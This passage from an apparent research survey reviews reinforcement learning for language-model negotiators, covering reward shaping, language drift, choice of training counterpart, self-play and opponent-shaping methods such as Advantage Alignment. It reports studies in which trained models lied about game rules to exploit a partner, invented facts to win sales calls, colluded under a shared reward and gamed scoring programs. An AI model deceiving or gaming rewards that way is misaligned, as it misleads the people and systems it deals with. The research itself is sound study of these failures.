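The model in training was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, and its opponent was a frozen copy. Each run had 3,000 training steps and took 1.5 to 3.5 days on a single graphics card. The models played ordinary rock-paper-scissors and two economic games. In the first economic game, two companies repeatedly set prices, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Earnings are scaled from 0 for no profit to 1 for a full monopoly profit, with 0.5 for perfect cooperation. In the second, a shop and a wholesaler negotiate a quantity and a price per unit. The trained model played the shop. A bargaining power of 0.5 means a balanced deal.

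| Update rule | Rock-paper-scissors: wins / losses | Price competition: earnings | Wholesale deal: bargaining power | Wholesale deal: average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% / 28.1% | -0.12 | 0.38 | -$334 |
| GRPO | 73.4% / 8.2% | 0.22 | 0.75 | $176 |
| DPO | 70.8% / 11.3% | 0.44 | 0.82 | $329 |
| STaR | 51.1% / 9.1% | -0.05 | 0.34 | -$323 |

DPO did best in both economic games and slightly worse than GRPO in rock-paper-scissors. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that DPO learns more by comparing replies directly, while STaR settles too early on the first pattern that works. They write that all the trained models substantially outperformed the untrained one, but in the wholesale game STaR had slightly lower bargaining power than the untrained model and almost the same profit.

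The ranking is weak evidence about negotiation in general. The results have no error bars, and all three methods used the shaped reward, not the game result alone. Leverage had a weight of 10 in that reward, so raising it by 0.2 added as much reward as turning a loss at rock-paper-scissors into a win. Even so, leverage in that game fell from 1.58 before training to 1.51 with GRPO and 1.54 with DPO. These models seem to have won by choosing better moves, not by making their opponent easier to beat.

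The opponent in the wholesale game also negotiated very badly. In the printed example, the wholesaler opens by offering hiking boots for $30 a pair, though they cost it $40. It eventually sells 15 pairs at $8.33 each, a loss of about $475. The untrained shop lost $334 on average, so it would have done better to refuse every deal. DPO may just have learned fastest to exploit a seller that miscalculated its own profits.

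In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the update rule mattered less. They compared GRPO with CISPO, which limits a token's weight in the update but never sets it to zero. Buyers trained with the two methods paid almost the same prices, though those trained with CISPO closed deals about 6 percentage points more often.

Some older systems learned from recorded negotiations instead of new ones. Bergemann and colleagues cite work from 2022 that applied conservative Q-learning to negotiation logs. Q-learning estimates the eventual payoff of each possible action, and the conservative version lowers its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the logs. The caution is needed because a log shows how a seller answered an offer of $40 but not how it would have answered $30. A simulated seller can answer both offers, which is a large part of why later researchers train against live models.

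### Rewards that spoil the language

Because an outcome reward doesn't depend on the wording of messages, training on it can spoil the language, as it did in 2017. The usual remedy then was to alternate reinforcement updates with imitation of human dialogues. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) show in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that this remedy is limited. They trained a word-by-word model with four reinforcement updates for every imitation update. Against a simulated partner, its average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but the number of different messages it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The model had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

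Alternating updates can also limit the score. Zhao and colleagues found this on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel. Without imitation updates, the word-by-word model learned to write strings of train numbers and days that met the scoring program's criteria but made no sense. Its success rate rose from 61% to 79%, while its perplexity on human text rose from 4.0 to 17.1. Adding one imitation update for every 100 reinforcement updates improved the language but limited the success rate. Imitation updates have another drawback in negotiation, because the human dialogues contain the concessions that the developer wants the model to stop making.

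*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He et al., 2018) proposed a different remedy. One part of the system chooses a move, such as proposing $50, and another turns it into a sentence. If reinforcement learning changes only the choice of moves, it can't garble the sentences. But the developer has to define the moves in advance, and Bergemann and colleagues note that such systems have limited flexibility in what they say. A buyer that has a move for "propose a price" but none for "point out the scratch in the third photo" can't learn to use the scratch as an argument.

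Zhao and colleagues kept this separation but let the system learn its own moves. Their most successful negotiator had an encoder that read the conversation and chose a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values. A decoder turned the code into a message. Both parts first learned from human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then changed only the encoder. Credit assignment is also easier with this design, because the model makes one decision per turn instead of one per word.

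| Model on Deal or No Deal | Perplexity | Average score | Agreement | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word by word, after reinforcement | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Learned codes, imitation only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Learned codes, after reinforcement | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The model with learned codes began with a lower score and ended slightly behind the word-by-word model, but it used a far wider range of messages. These included questions about preferences, proposals for different splits and repeated demands for the items worth most to it. However, it could only recombine what the decoder had learned from people. The choice of code also mattered a great deal. Training was often unstable with continuous numbers instead of symbols, and the researchers suspect this was because the encoder began producing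 codes that the decoder had never seen.

Large language models start with much better language, and researchers now mostly rely on the KL penalty to preserve it. The penalty applies to changes in tactics as well as wording. If the original model would have offered $50, an offer of $10 counts as drift just as a garbled word does, so a strong penalty also discourages new tactics. The penalty's strength varies a hundredfold, from 0.001 for Miceli-Barone and colleagues to 0.1 for Conchello Vendrell and colleagues.

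Weakening the penalty can improve results while making the conversation pointless. In the game where the model couldn't play paper, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.001. The win rate rose from 41.7% to 57.9%, but the model now played scissors every time and largely ignored the conversation. This policy worked well against this opponent, but one that noticed the pattern could have beaten it every time by playing rock. When the researchers instead added a reward for randomness, the conversations became longer and more varied, but the win rate fell to 16.6%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

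Recent models still have language problems, though not always the same ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that after training, Qwen3-8B made far more aggressive offers but wrote much the same bland pleasantries as before. In one sale of salt, the trained seller wrote, "Let's discuss a mutually agreeable deal", and asked for $7.00, although the buyer's limit was $6.17. Their format has separate fields for the message and the price, so the model could change its prices without changing its words.

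Piche and colleagues did see language drift in some of their failed runs. They trace it to a mismatch between the probabilities used in training and those with which the model had generated its text. This caused bad updates that damaged the language, and the model stopped following the required format. They also tried the Trust-and-Split settings they had tuned for Qwen, unchanged, on Olmo3 7B. After about 400 steps, the model's choice of words became much more random, and all three runs ended in malformed output.

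## Choosing the counterpart the model trains against

Training reinforces whatever scored well in practice negotiations, which depends on the counterpart. The 2017 Deal or No Deal model learned to repeat its demands because its practice partner tended to give in. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced this weakness to the conversations the partner had learned from and tried to correct it.

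### A partner that agrees to almost anything

About 80% of the human conversations in the Deal or No Deal data end in agreement, so a partner trained to imitate them tends to agree too, even on terrible terms. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, two models had to divide two books, a hat and three balls. For the imitation model, the hat was worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The reinforcement-trained model proposed taking the hat and all the balls, and the imitation model replied "deal". It got only the books and scored 0, the same as if it had walked away, while its opponent scored 8.

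A model that practises against this partner rarely loses a deal by asking for too much, so it gets little chance to learn that conceding can be worthwhile. The problem became obvious when Chawla and colleagues had two copies of the trained model negotiate with each other. Each averaged 1.07 points overall but 6.23 in completed deals, so they agreed only about 17% of the time.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they froze the stubborn model and used it as a harder partner for a new learner, which started again from the imitation model. Both sides scored zero if a conversation reached 20 messages, so a learner that did not compromise with this partner scored nothing. Second, they tried a "fair" reward, which subtracted three quarters of the gap between the two scores from the model's own points. An 8–0 split was then worth 2 to the model, and a 6–6 split 6.

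Combining two rewards with three practice partners gave six models, and each negotiated with about 100 people. Failed negotiations count as zero in the first two columns of points.

| Reward | Practice partner | Model's points | Person's points | No deal | Model's points, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
| Own points | Fair model | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
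| Own points | Stubborn model | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair model | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Stubborn model | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 6.12 |

For models rewarded only for their own points, practising against the stubborn partner halved the rate of failed negotiations. These models also learned some logrolling. In one example, the model tried to get a ball and a book, and the person cared only about the book. The model gave up the book for two hats worth the same to it, and ended with 7 points while the person got 10.

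Chawla and colleagues call this model superior to the others, but most of the benefit went to the people it negotiated with. Their average score rose by about 1.5 points, while the model's own rose by only 0.3. The differences between the six models' own scores were not statistically significant. So although the experiment is good evidence that a model learns to compromise by training against a harder partner, it only weakly supports the claim that compromising raised the model's own score.

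### What each kind of counterpart can teach

Researchers have since used five main kinds of counterpart.

| Counterpart | What the learner can exploit | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model | Any habit of that model, including its mistakes | How other negotiators respond, or what happens when a counterpart catches on |
| A frozen model whose moves a program checks | Habits that break no rule, such as settling just above cost | The same, and how to deal with a counterpart that makes invalid moves |
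| A pool of frozen models | Habits they share, and the weakest member | What happens when a counterpart catches on |
| The model itself | Conventions that both copies share | How to deal with a negotiator that has different habits |
| A second model that is also learning | Conventions that the pair develops | How to deal with habits that the second model never develops |

The main advantage of a frozen counterpart is that the same tactic earns the same average score throughout training. If the counterpart also changes, a falling score could mean that the learner got worse or that the counterpart got better. Bergemann and colleagues chose a frozen GPT-4.1 for this reason. They also wanted to prevent two learning models from drifting into degenerate behavior together, and they considered GPT-4.1 a strong enough bargainer to learn from. They acknowledge that their model trained against only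 one style of negotiation, and recommend more varied opponents for future work.

Checking the counterpart's moves removes some of the easiest gains. The practice seller that Liu and colleagues used could not sell at a loss, because the environment intercepted any reply below its cost. But a buyer can still learn to exploit a seller that breaks no rule, such as one that always settles slightly above cost when the buyer names a final price.

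### The gap between practice and deployment

Wang and colleagues call the cost of relying on one frozen counterpart the static-counterpart mismatch. They define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{mismatch}} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}}$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the model's average reward against its practice partner and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its average reward against the counterparts it meets in use. Suppose a model has learned to repeat a demand worth 8 points. Its practice partner gives in half the time and otherwise walks away, so the model averages 4 points. If other counterparts give in only a tenth of the time, it averages 0.8 against them, and the mismatch is 3.2.

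The researchers also prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{mismatch}} = \text{Cov}(R,\ 1-\bar w)$$

where *R* is the reward from a practice conversation and $\bar w$ is how likely that conversation would be with the new counterparts, relative to its likelihood in practice. In the example, conversations in which the partner gives in are a fifth as likely outside practice ($\bar w$ = 0.2), and those in which it walks away are 1.8 times as likely. The covariance is again 3.2. The mismatch is therefore large when a model earns most of its points from replies that its practice partner gives often and others give rarely.

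The formula doesn't distinguish a model that has overfitted to one partner from a model that has met a tougher one. Bergemann and colleagues' 14B buyer won a much smaller share of the surplus from o3-mini than from GPT-4.1 even before training. If a trained model's share drops against a new partner, some of that drop would therefore have occurred without training, and a fair test should compare the trained model's drop with the untrained model's.

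### Two models with separate rewards

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train both sides of the conversation. Their method is called IB-RL, for Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning. The two models play against each other, but neither learns from the other's reward. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program decides which versions will play. In 70% of rounds, both models face the other's current version. In 20%, the first model faces an older version of the second, and in 10% the second faces an older version of the first. The program saves these older versions in a pool as training goes on.
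2. The models play several conversations for each scenario, and the program scores each conversation separately for the two roles.
3. It compares each model's scores only with that model's other attempts at the same scenario.
4. It updates each model using only the tokens that model wrote. The older versions don't change.

The two models also learn at different speeds. In the telesales experiment, the model playing the customer updates half as often as the seller, with a learning rate a tenth as large. This prevents both sides from making large changes at the same time. Because separate models play the two roles, an update to the customer's behavior can't accidentally change the seller's.

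The researchers first tested the method on Deal or No Deal, using Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with one-sided training against either a frozen Qwen model of the same size or DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 was the held-out counterpart, which none of the models had trained against.

The table shows the results for the 9B models over 1,000 test scenarios. Each cell gives the agreement rate, followed by that rate multiplied by the model's average score in agreed deals. The second number would be 1 if the model got everything it values in every negotiation.

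| Training | Practice partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, against Qwen | 89.7%, 0.68 | 79.4%, 0.29 | 59.6%, 0.19 | 56.3%, 0.34 |
| One-sided, against DeepSeek | 86.4%, 0.53 | 88.4%, 0.52 | 86.4%, 0.53 | 46.2%, 0.30 |
| IB-RL, first model | 97.4%, 0.55 | 94.8%, 0.56 | 98.4%, 0.57 | 71.9%, 0.50 |
| IB-RL, second model | 97.4%, 0.79 | 92.9%, 0.63 | 92.7%, 0.57 | 70.6%, 0.49 |

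The overall score of the model that practised against Qwen fell by more than half against GLM-5.2, because it reached fewer deals and the deals were much worse. Agreement rates understate this drop because they don't measure how good the deals are.

The model trained against DeepSeek scored almost the same against GLM-5.2 as against DeepSeek. So a frozen counterpart doesn't always cause a mismatch, at least when it is strong and the new counterpart is similarly strong. Wang and colleagues cite the trained model's low agreement rate with its own copy as evidence of overfitting. But two hard bargainers may fail to agree because neither gives way, as happened with the copies in Chawla and colleagues' experiment. The IB-RL models also agreed much less often with copies of themselves than with each other.

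IB-RL's advantage is smaller in overall score than in agreement rate. Against DeepSeek, the first IB-RL model reached a deal in 98.4% of scenarios, compared with 86.4% for the best one-sided model. But it got slightly less from each deal, so its overall score was about 0.57, compared with the one-sided model's 0.53. The one-sided model had an advantage in this test because it had trained against DeepSeek. Against GLM-5.2, which none of the models had trained against, the IB-RL models scored 0.56 and 0.63, and the one-sided model scored 0.52. The researchers report significance tests for the agreement rates but not for the overall scores.

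The smaller models gained more. Against DeepSeek, the two 4B IB-RL models scored about 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.26 for the better one-sided 4B model.

The two 9B models that trained together split things unevenly. When they agreed, the second model averaged 8.1 points out of 10 and the first only 5.6, even though the game treats both players alike. The pair had apparently settled into a pattern where the first model gave way. This hurt the first model little against other opponents, since it did about as well against GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek as against its partner.

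### Selling cars by phone

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese companies Dcar and ByteDance also trained models for a sales task, in which a seller phones someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to contact them on WeChat, a messaging app. The models first learned from about 50,000 transcripts of real calls, then practised with 3,000 simulated customer profiles. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored both sides, so the rewards were not verifiable. The seller's score depended mainly on the outcome, and the customer's on how realistic the customer was.

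For the test, GPT-5.5 played customers with 500 different profiles, and each seller called every customer three times. The researchers' main measure is the share of customers who agreed in at least one of the three calls. The success rate per call, calculated here from their published figures, is lower. The hallucination rate is how often the seller invented facts.

| Seller | Success in at least one of three calls | Success per call | Hallucination rate |
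|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, transcripts only | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 4B, against a frozen 4B customer | 37.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| 4B, against DeepSeek | 22.4% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
| 4B, IB-RL | 53.4% | 22.9% | 28.6% |
| 9B, transcripts only | 62.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| 9B, against a frozen 9B customer | 78.8% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| 9B, against DeepSeek | 84.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| 9B, against a pool of three | 64.2% | 31.5% | 8.5% |
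| 9B, IB-RL | 89.6% | 58.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, no training for the task | 85.4% | 54.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no training for the task | 83.6% | 50.2% | 26.8% |

At both model sizes, IB-RL produced the most successful seller, but that seller invented more facts than one trained on transcripts alone. The hallucination rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5% at 9B and from 10.3% to 28.6% at 4B, the highest in the table. GLM-5.2 was almost as successful as the 9B IB-RL seller and hallucinated less than half as often. Inventing facts may have helped the seller because the test customer was instructed to become more willing when given concrete information, and to leave factual conflicts for a separate model to judge after the call.

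Two people checked 200 of the calls, and each agreed with the simulator 92% of the time about whether the customer had consented. This supports the way the researchers counted successes, but it doesn't show that real customers would respond as GPT-5.5 did.

The 9B seller learned more from training against DeepSeek, the strongest practice partner, than against a frozen customer of its own size, but the 4B seller learned less. One possible reason is that a weak seller almost never persuades a demanding customer, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce.

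During training, the researchers also measured the sellers against one fixed customer model. The one-sided seller improved and then levelled off. The IB-RL seller improved and then got worse, even though the finished model did best in the final test. A developer who watched only the fixed customer might have stopped the better run early.

### Why the rewards have to stay separate

When Wang and colleagues gave the 9B seller and customer a shared reward, the seller succeeded in at least one of three calls with only 38.0% of customers, down from 62.8% before any reinforcement learning. The hallucination rate rose to 23.9%. The researchers say the two models developed collusive conventions, patterns of conversation that scored well without making the seller better at its job.

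In another version, the models kept separate rewards, but the program compared both models' scores with a single average. The success rate was 78.8%. A single average is a problem because the two rewards were on different scales. In the main run, the customer's rewards were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, while the seller's were around 0.3. With a combined average of 0.55, an unusually good sales call that scored 0.45 would still get a negative advantage.

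Removing both the pool of older versions and the different update speeds caused training to fail. The seller's reward began to fall after about 25 iterations as the seller repeated stock phrases, and the researchers stopped the run at iteration 39 of a planned 90. They removed the two safeguards together, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would have been enough.

### Pools of different models

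A pool of existing models would be a simpler way to expose a learner to variety, but the 9B seller trained with DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and a larger Qwen model as customers did worse than the sellers trained with just one. Its success rate rose only from 62.8% to 64.2%. During training, it scored an average of 0.41 with DeepSeek, 0.34 with GLM-5.2 and 0.33 with Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning from the other two customers interfered with the strategy that was working on DeepSeek.

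They conclude that variety can't replace a counterpart that learns, but one pool on one task is thin evidence for that. Each customer supplied only about 4,000 practice calls, and the seller may have needed more to learn three styles at once. Chawla and colleagues had also wanted to train against a range of partners, but found that training became unstable when the partner wasn't fixed. They suspected that the short conversations in Deal or No Deal gave the model too little time to work out what kind of partner it faced. There is a good argument for training against varied counterparts, but little evidence yet that it works.

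A pool can also lack competition from other negotiators on the learner's own side. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers and shippers first negotiated prices in pairs. A matching procedure then chose among the agreed deals, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier, so a carrier could agree on a price with a shipper and still lose to another carrier that offered less. One carrier policy, which was not a language model, had trained only in isolated negotiations. It was matched with a shipper 62% of the time in one condition but only 16% when shippers were scarce.

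A second policy, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition. But in two of the three conditions, it earned less than any of the other eight systems when playing the shipper. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to a fault that gave some inputs different values in the tournament than in training. The poor earnings therefore don't show that training against rivals makes a policy a worse bargainer.

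### When the model plays itself

Self-play gives the learner an opponent that improves with it, and has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss. A model that finds a strategy no opponent can beat on average can use it safely against a stranger. Liao and colleagues note that self-play is guaranteed to find such strategies in certain two-player games of this kind, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

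The guarantee doesn't extend to negotiation, where both sides can gain from a deal and many deals are stable. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller needs at least $60. In one training run, the model playing both roles might settle on a price of $70, and in another on $90. Either price works as long as both sides expect it. But if the buyer from the first run meets the seller from the second, the buyer won't pay more than $70 and the seller won't accept less than $90. They lose a $40 surplus, even though both reached agreement easily in training.

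The convention can also be wasteful. Two copies might learn to split every type of item evenly and reject anything else. Neither would then gain by proposing a swap that would benefit both, because the other would reject it.

Liao and colleagues tested self-play on Deal or No Deal with three rewards. The selfish reward was a player's own points, and the prosocial reward was the two players' total. Cao and colleagues had used both. The third reward was a player's own points minus the other's, which made the game zero-sum. The table shows how GPT-3.5 did after ten rounds of self-play with the selfish and prosocial rewards. A deal is efficient if it is Pareto optimal.

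| Scoring | Agreement with itself | Efficient deals with itself | Agreement with people | Efficient deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 96.4% | 46.0% | 76.5% | 49.0% |
| Shared total | 91.0% | 89.6% | 64.0% | 38.0% |

With a shared total, nearly every deal between copies was efficient, but only about 59% of deals with people were. Private conventions between the copies would produce this gap, but people also made mistakes, and some didn't read the model's longer messages in full. The model's average score with people still rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of a possible 19 before starting to fall in the last few rounds. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to become dependent on its own habits. They also suggest that playing against itself may provide some of the variety of a pool, because a language model can imitate many kinds of people.

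The model did worst when the two sides were strictly opposed, even though self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantee in that setting. It learned to reach agreement with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials it often failed to agree with people. Rational players have little reason to talk in such a game, because whoever would lose from a deal can refuse it. Few games therefore produced a positive score to learn from, and the guarantee helps little in practice if training never finds the good strategies.

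In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models in a game where two players trade five kinds of resource, and whoever ends up with the more valuable collection wins. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained through self-play, its training reward rose while its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. Nearly all the practice games had started ending the same way, which left the update almost nothing to reinforce.

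Wang, Luo and colleagues detect stalled learning by tracking how varied the results are and whether a short-term average of the reward still differs from a long-term one. When both measures suggest a stall, the program penalizes the common result and gives extra credit to rare successes. Suppose almost every game is a draw, worth 0, and the short-term average has ranged from -0.3 to 0.2 during training. At full strength, the correction subtracts the highest average, 0.2, from the reward for a draw and the lowest, -0.3, from the reward for a win. A draw then has an advantage of -0.2, and a win, worth 1, has an advantage of 1.3.

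The correction raised the 4B model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 from 20.4% with ordinary GRPO self-play to 43.7%. Against GPT-5.1, it rose only from 15.2% to 17.8%. The scoring counts only who wins, not how much each side gains, so these results are limited evidence of how well the model makes deals. In the 2017 example, swapping a hat for a book helped both sides, but under this scoring the person would have lost with or without the swap.

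## What happens when every side keeps learning

Wang and colleagues let the counterpart learn too, mainly so that the finished models would do better with partners they had not trained with. But when both sides learn, the pair can end up with less than it had at the start, even though each model's updates improve its own score against its current partner.

### Ten coins, round after round

Suppose two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and they swap these values every round. Both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims add up to ten or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

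The pair earns most if the agent with the low value claims nothing. The other agent then gets 100 points, and after two rounds each has had 100. But the low-value agent can always do slightly better in the current round by claiming all ten coins. Its partner also claims ten, so each gets five, which gives the low-value agent 5 points instead of 0 and its partner 50 instead of 100.

Whether this benefits the agent in the long run depends on how its partner reacts. The table shows an agent's total over ten rounds if it has the low value in the first round.

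| Agent's policy | Partner never grabs | Partner grabs only after the agent has | Partner always grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coins when its value is low | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Always grabs | 525 | 275 | 275 |

Against a partner that never grabs, grabbing earns the agent 25 more points, so training makes it more likely. The partner is also learning from its own scores. Grabbing gains it 5 points whether or not the agent grabbed first, so it learns to grab every time, not just in retaliation. Both then earn 275 instead of 500, and neither can do better by stopping alone, because its score would drop to 250.

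A policy that earned 525 points against an earlier version of its partner earns only 275 against the current one. Games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off are called social dilemmas. In these games, restraint can benefit a player only if the partner responds to it, and ordinary training gives neither side a reason to start responding.

### A round of Trust-and-Split

Apart from the strict alternation of values, these are the payoffs of Trust-and-Split, the game that Piche and colleagues designed to study this problem in language models. A round works as follows:

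1. The program privately gives each agent rock, paper or scissors, and never gives both the same hand. The agent whose hand wins values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1.
2. One agent sends a message and the other replies. They can write whatever they like, including lies. The agent that writes first changes every round.
3. Both submit their claims at the same time, and the program divides the coins.
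4. The program reveals both hands and both claims before the next round.

An agent holding paper doesn't know what the coins are worth to it until it learns whether its partner has rock or scissors. Honest messages therefore help both sides. The program reveals the hands, so an agent can punish a partner that lied.

The researchers also used two games without messages. In one, the agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each can see how much the other values the items. The other is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B.

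Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. Each model played against itself, and each side was rewarded for its own points. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all began with some cooperation and lost it during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

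The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split usually told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since their partners claimed everything regardless of the message.

Lying did work against a more cooperative partner. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to take advantage of it. In one pattern, the Qwen model had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, but the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning on arithmetic, didn't check the rule, and accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with little reasoning, had a similar result after about 150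 steps. Both partners might have caught the lie with more time to reason, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Adding the other side's advantage

In opponent shaping, an agent learns while taking into account how its actions change what the other side learns. The first such method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), calculates the other side's next update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how ordinary learners kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA agents surprised their developers by rediscovering tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is 49 quintillion for a model with 7 billion parameters.

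Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a much cheaper method. They assume that each side learns to maximize its own reward, and that the other side is more likely to take actions that pay it well:

$$\pi^2(b\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q^2(s,b)\big)$$

Here *b* is the other side's action in situation *s*, $Q^2$ is the total reward it can expect after that action, and β sets how strongly it favors better-paying actions. The derivation then has four steps:

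1. An ordinary update changes the probability of the agent's own action $a_t$ in proportion to the agent's advantage, which gives the term $A^1_t\nabla\log\pi^1(a_t)$. If the agent can also influence the other side's action $b_t$, there is a second term, $A^1_t\nabla\log\pi^2(b_t)$. This encourages the other side's action if the agent did well when it happened.
2. The agent can't adjust the other side's probabilities directly, but it can make an action pay better. Under the second assumption, and ignoring the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1, the second term becomes $\beta A^1_t\nabla Q^2(s_t,b_t)$.
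3. The agent influences how well $b_t$ pays through its own later actions. Each later action $a_k$ contributes $A^2_k\nabla\log\pi^1(a_k)$, where $A^2_k$ is the other side's advantage in that later round.
4. Grouping these contributions by the agent's action gives the total credit for what it does in round *t*:

$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The added term is the other side's current advantage multiplied by the agent's own past advantages. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight. (Followed strictly, the derivation weights all earlier rounds equally. Duque and colleagues do this in their own code, and divide by the number of rounds so far.)

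Suppose an agent in Trust-and-Split has the losing hand. As in the experiments, points are divided by 100. Leaving the coins has an advantage of -0.05 for the agent and 0.5 for its partner, and grabbing them has the opposite effect. The table sets β to 1 and ignores discounting. The agent's past advantages add up to 0.4 if earlier rounds went well for it and -0.4 if they went badly.

| Earlier rounds | Action now | Agent's own advantage | Added term | Total credit |
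|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went well | Leaves the coins | -0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Went well | Grabs | 0.05 | 0.4 × -0.5 = -0.20 | -0.15 |
| Went badly | Leaves the coins | -0.05 | -0.4 × 0.5 = -0.20 | -0.25 |
| Went badly | Grabs | 0.05 | -0.4 × -0.5 = 0.20 | 0.25 |

An ordinary update uses only the agent's own advantage, so it favors grabbing the coins in both cases. With the added term, the update favors leaving them after good rounds and grabbing them after bad ones. The model can learn both responses because its input includes what happened in earlier rounds.

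If β, which sets the strength of the added term, is too small, training still ends in greedy play, but if it is too large, agents can raise the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 2 for Trust-and-Split.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual grabbing is one such equilibrium, so the method can steer two learners away from greedy play but, in theory, cannot move them out of it once they have fully settled there.

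### Payoffs against cooperators and grabbers

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment in eight runs. For comparison, they trained greedy agents with ordinary GRPO and cooperative agents with GRPO using the sum of both sides' points as the reward. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
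| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum-trained with sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-trained with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum-trained | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two agents trained on the sum average nearly 50 points per round with each other, which is the maximum. But a sum-trained agent gets only 17.5 with a greedy partner and never learns to retaliate. The greedy agent earns 50.6, less than a point more than sum-trained agents earn with each other, while its partner loses over 32 points per round.

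The Advantage Alignment agents lost slightly to greedy ones, but they made greed unprofitable. A greedy agent earned 30.0 against them, while they earned 41.6 with each other. In one printed game, an agent grabbed the coins the round after its partner had, then cooperated again once its partner did.

The average of 41.6 covers eight runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, which is close to full cooperation. A developer using the method would need to check whether a run had produced a greedy or a cooperative agent.

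Agents trained with Advantage Alignment aren't generous, either. They took more than an equal share from agents trained on summed rewards. In the game with hats, books and balls, they earned 134.0 points per round against a program that always cooperated, while the program earned 102.7. A partner that never retaliates gives a self-interested agent little reason to hold back. When paired with each other, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 points, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 82.5 points.

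The greedy agents in these tests had stopped learning, and a partner that is still learning might find a weakness they missed. So the researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary GRPO to train new agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because that earned them more. This is the strongest evidence for the method, since the same kind of training had taught a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. But only the new agents were learning in this test, and the researchers don't report what happens when an Advantage Alignment agent and an ordinary learner train together from the start.

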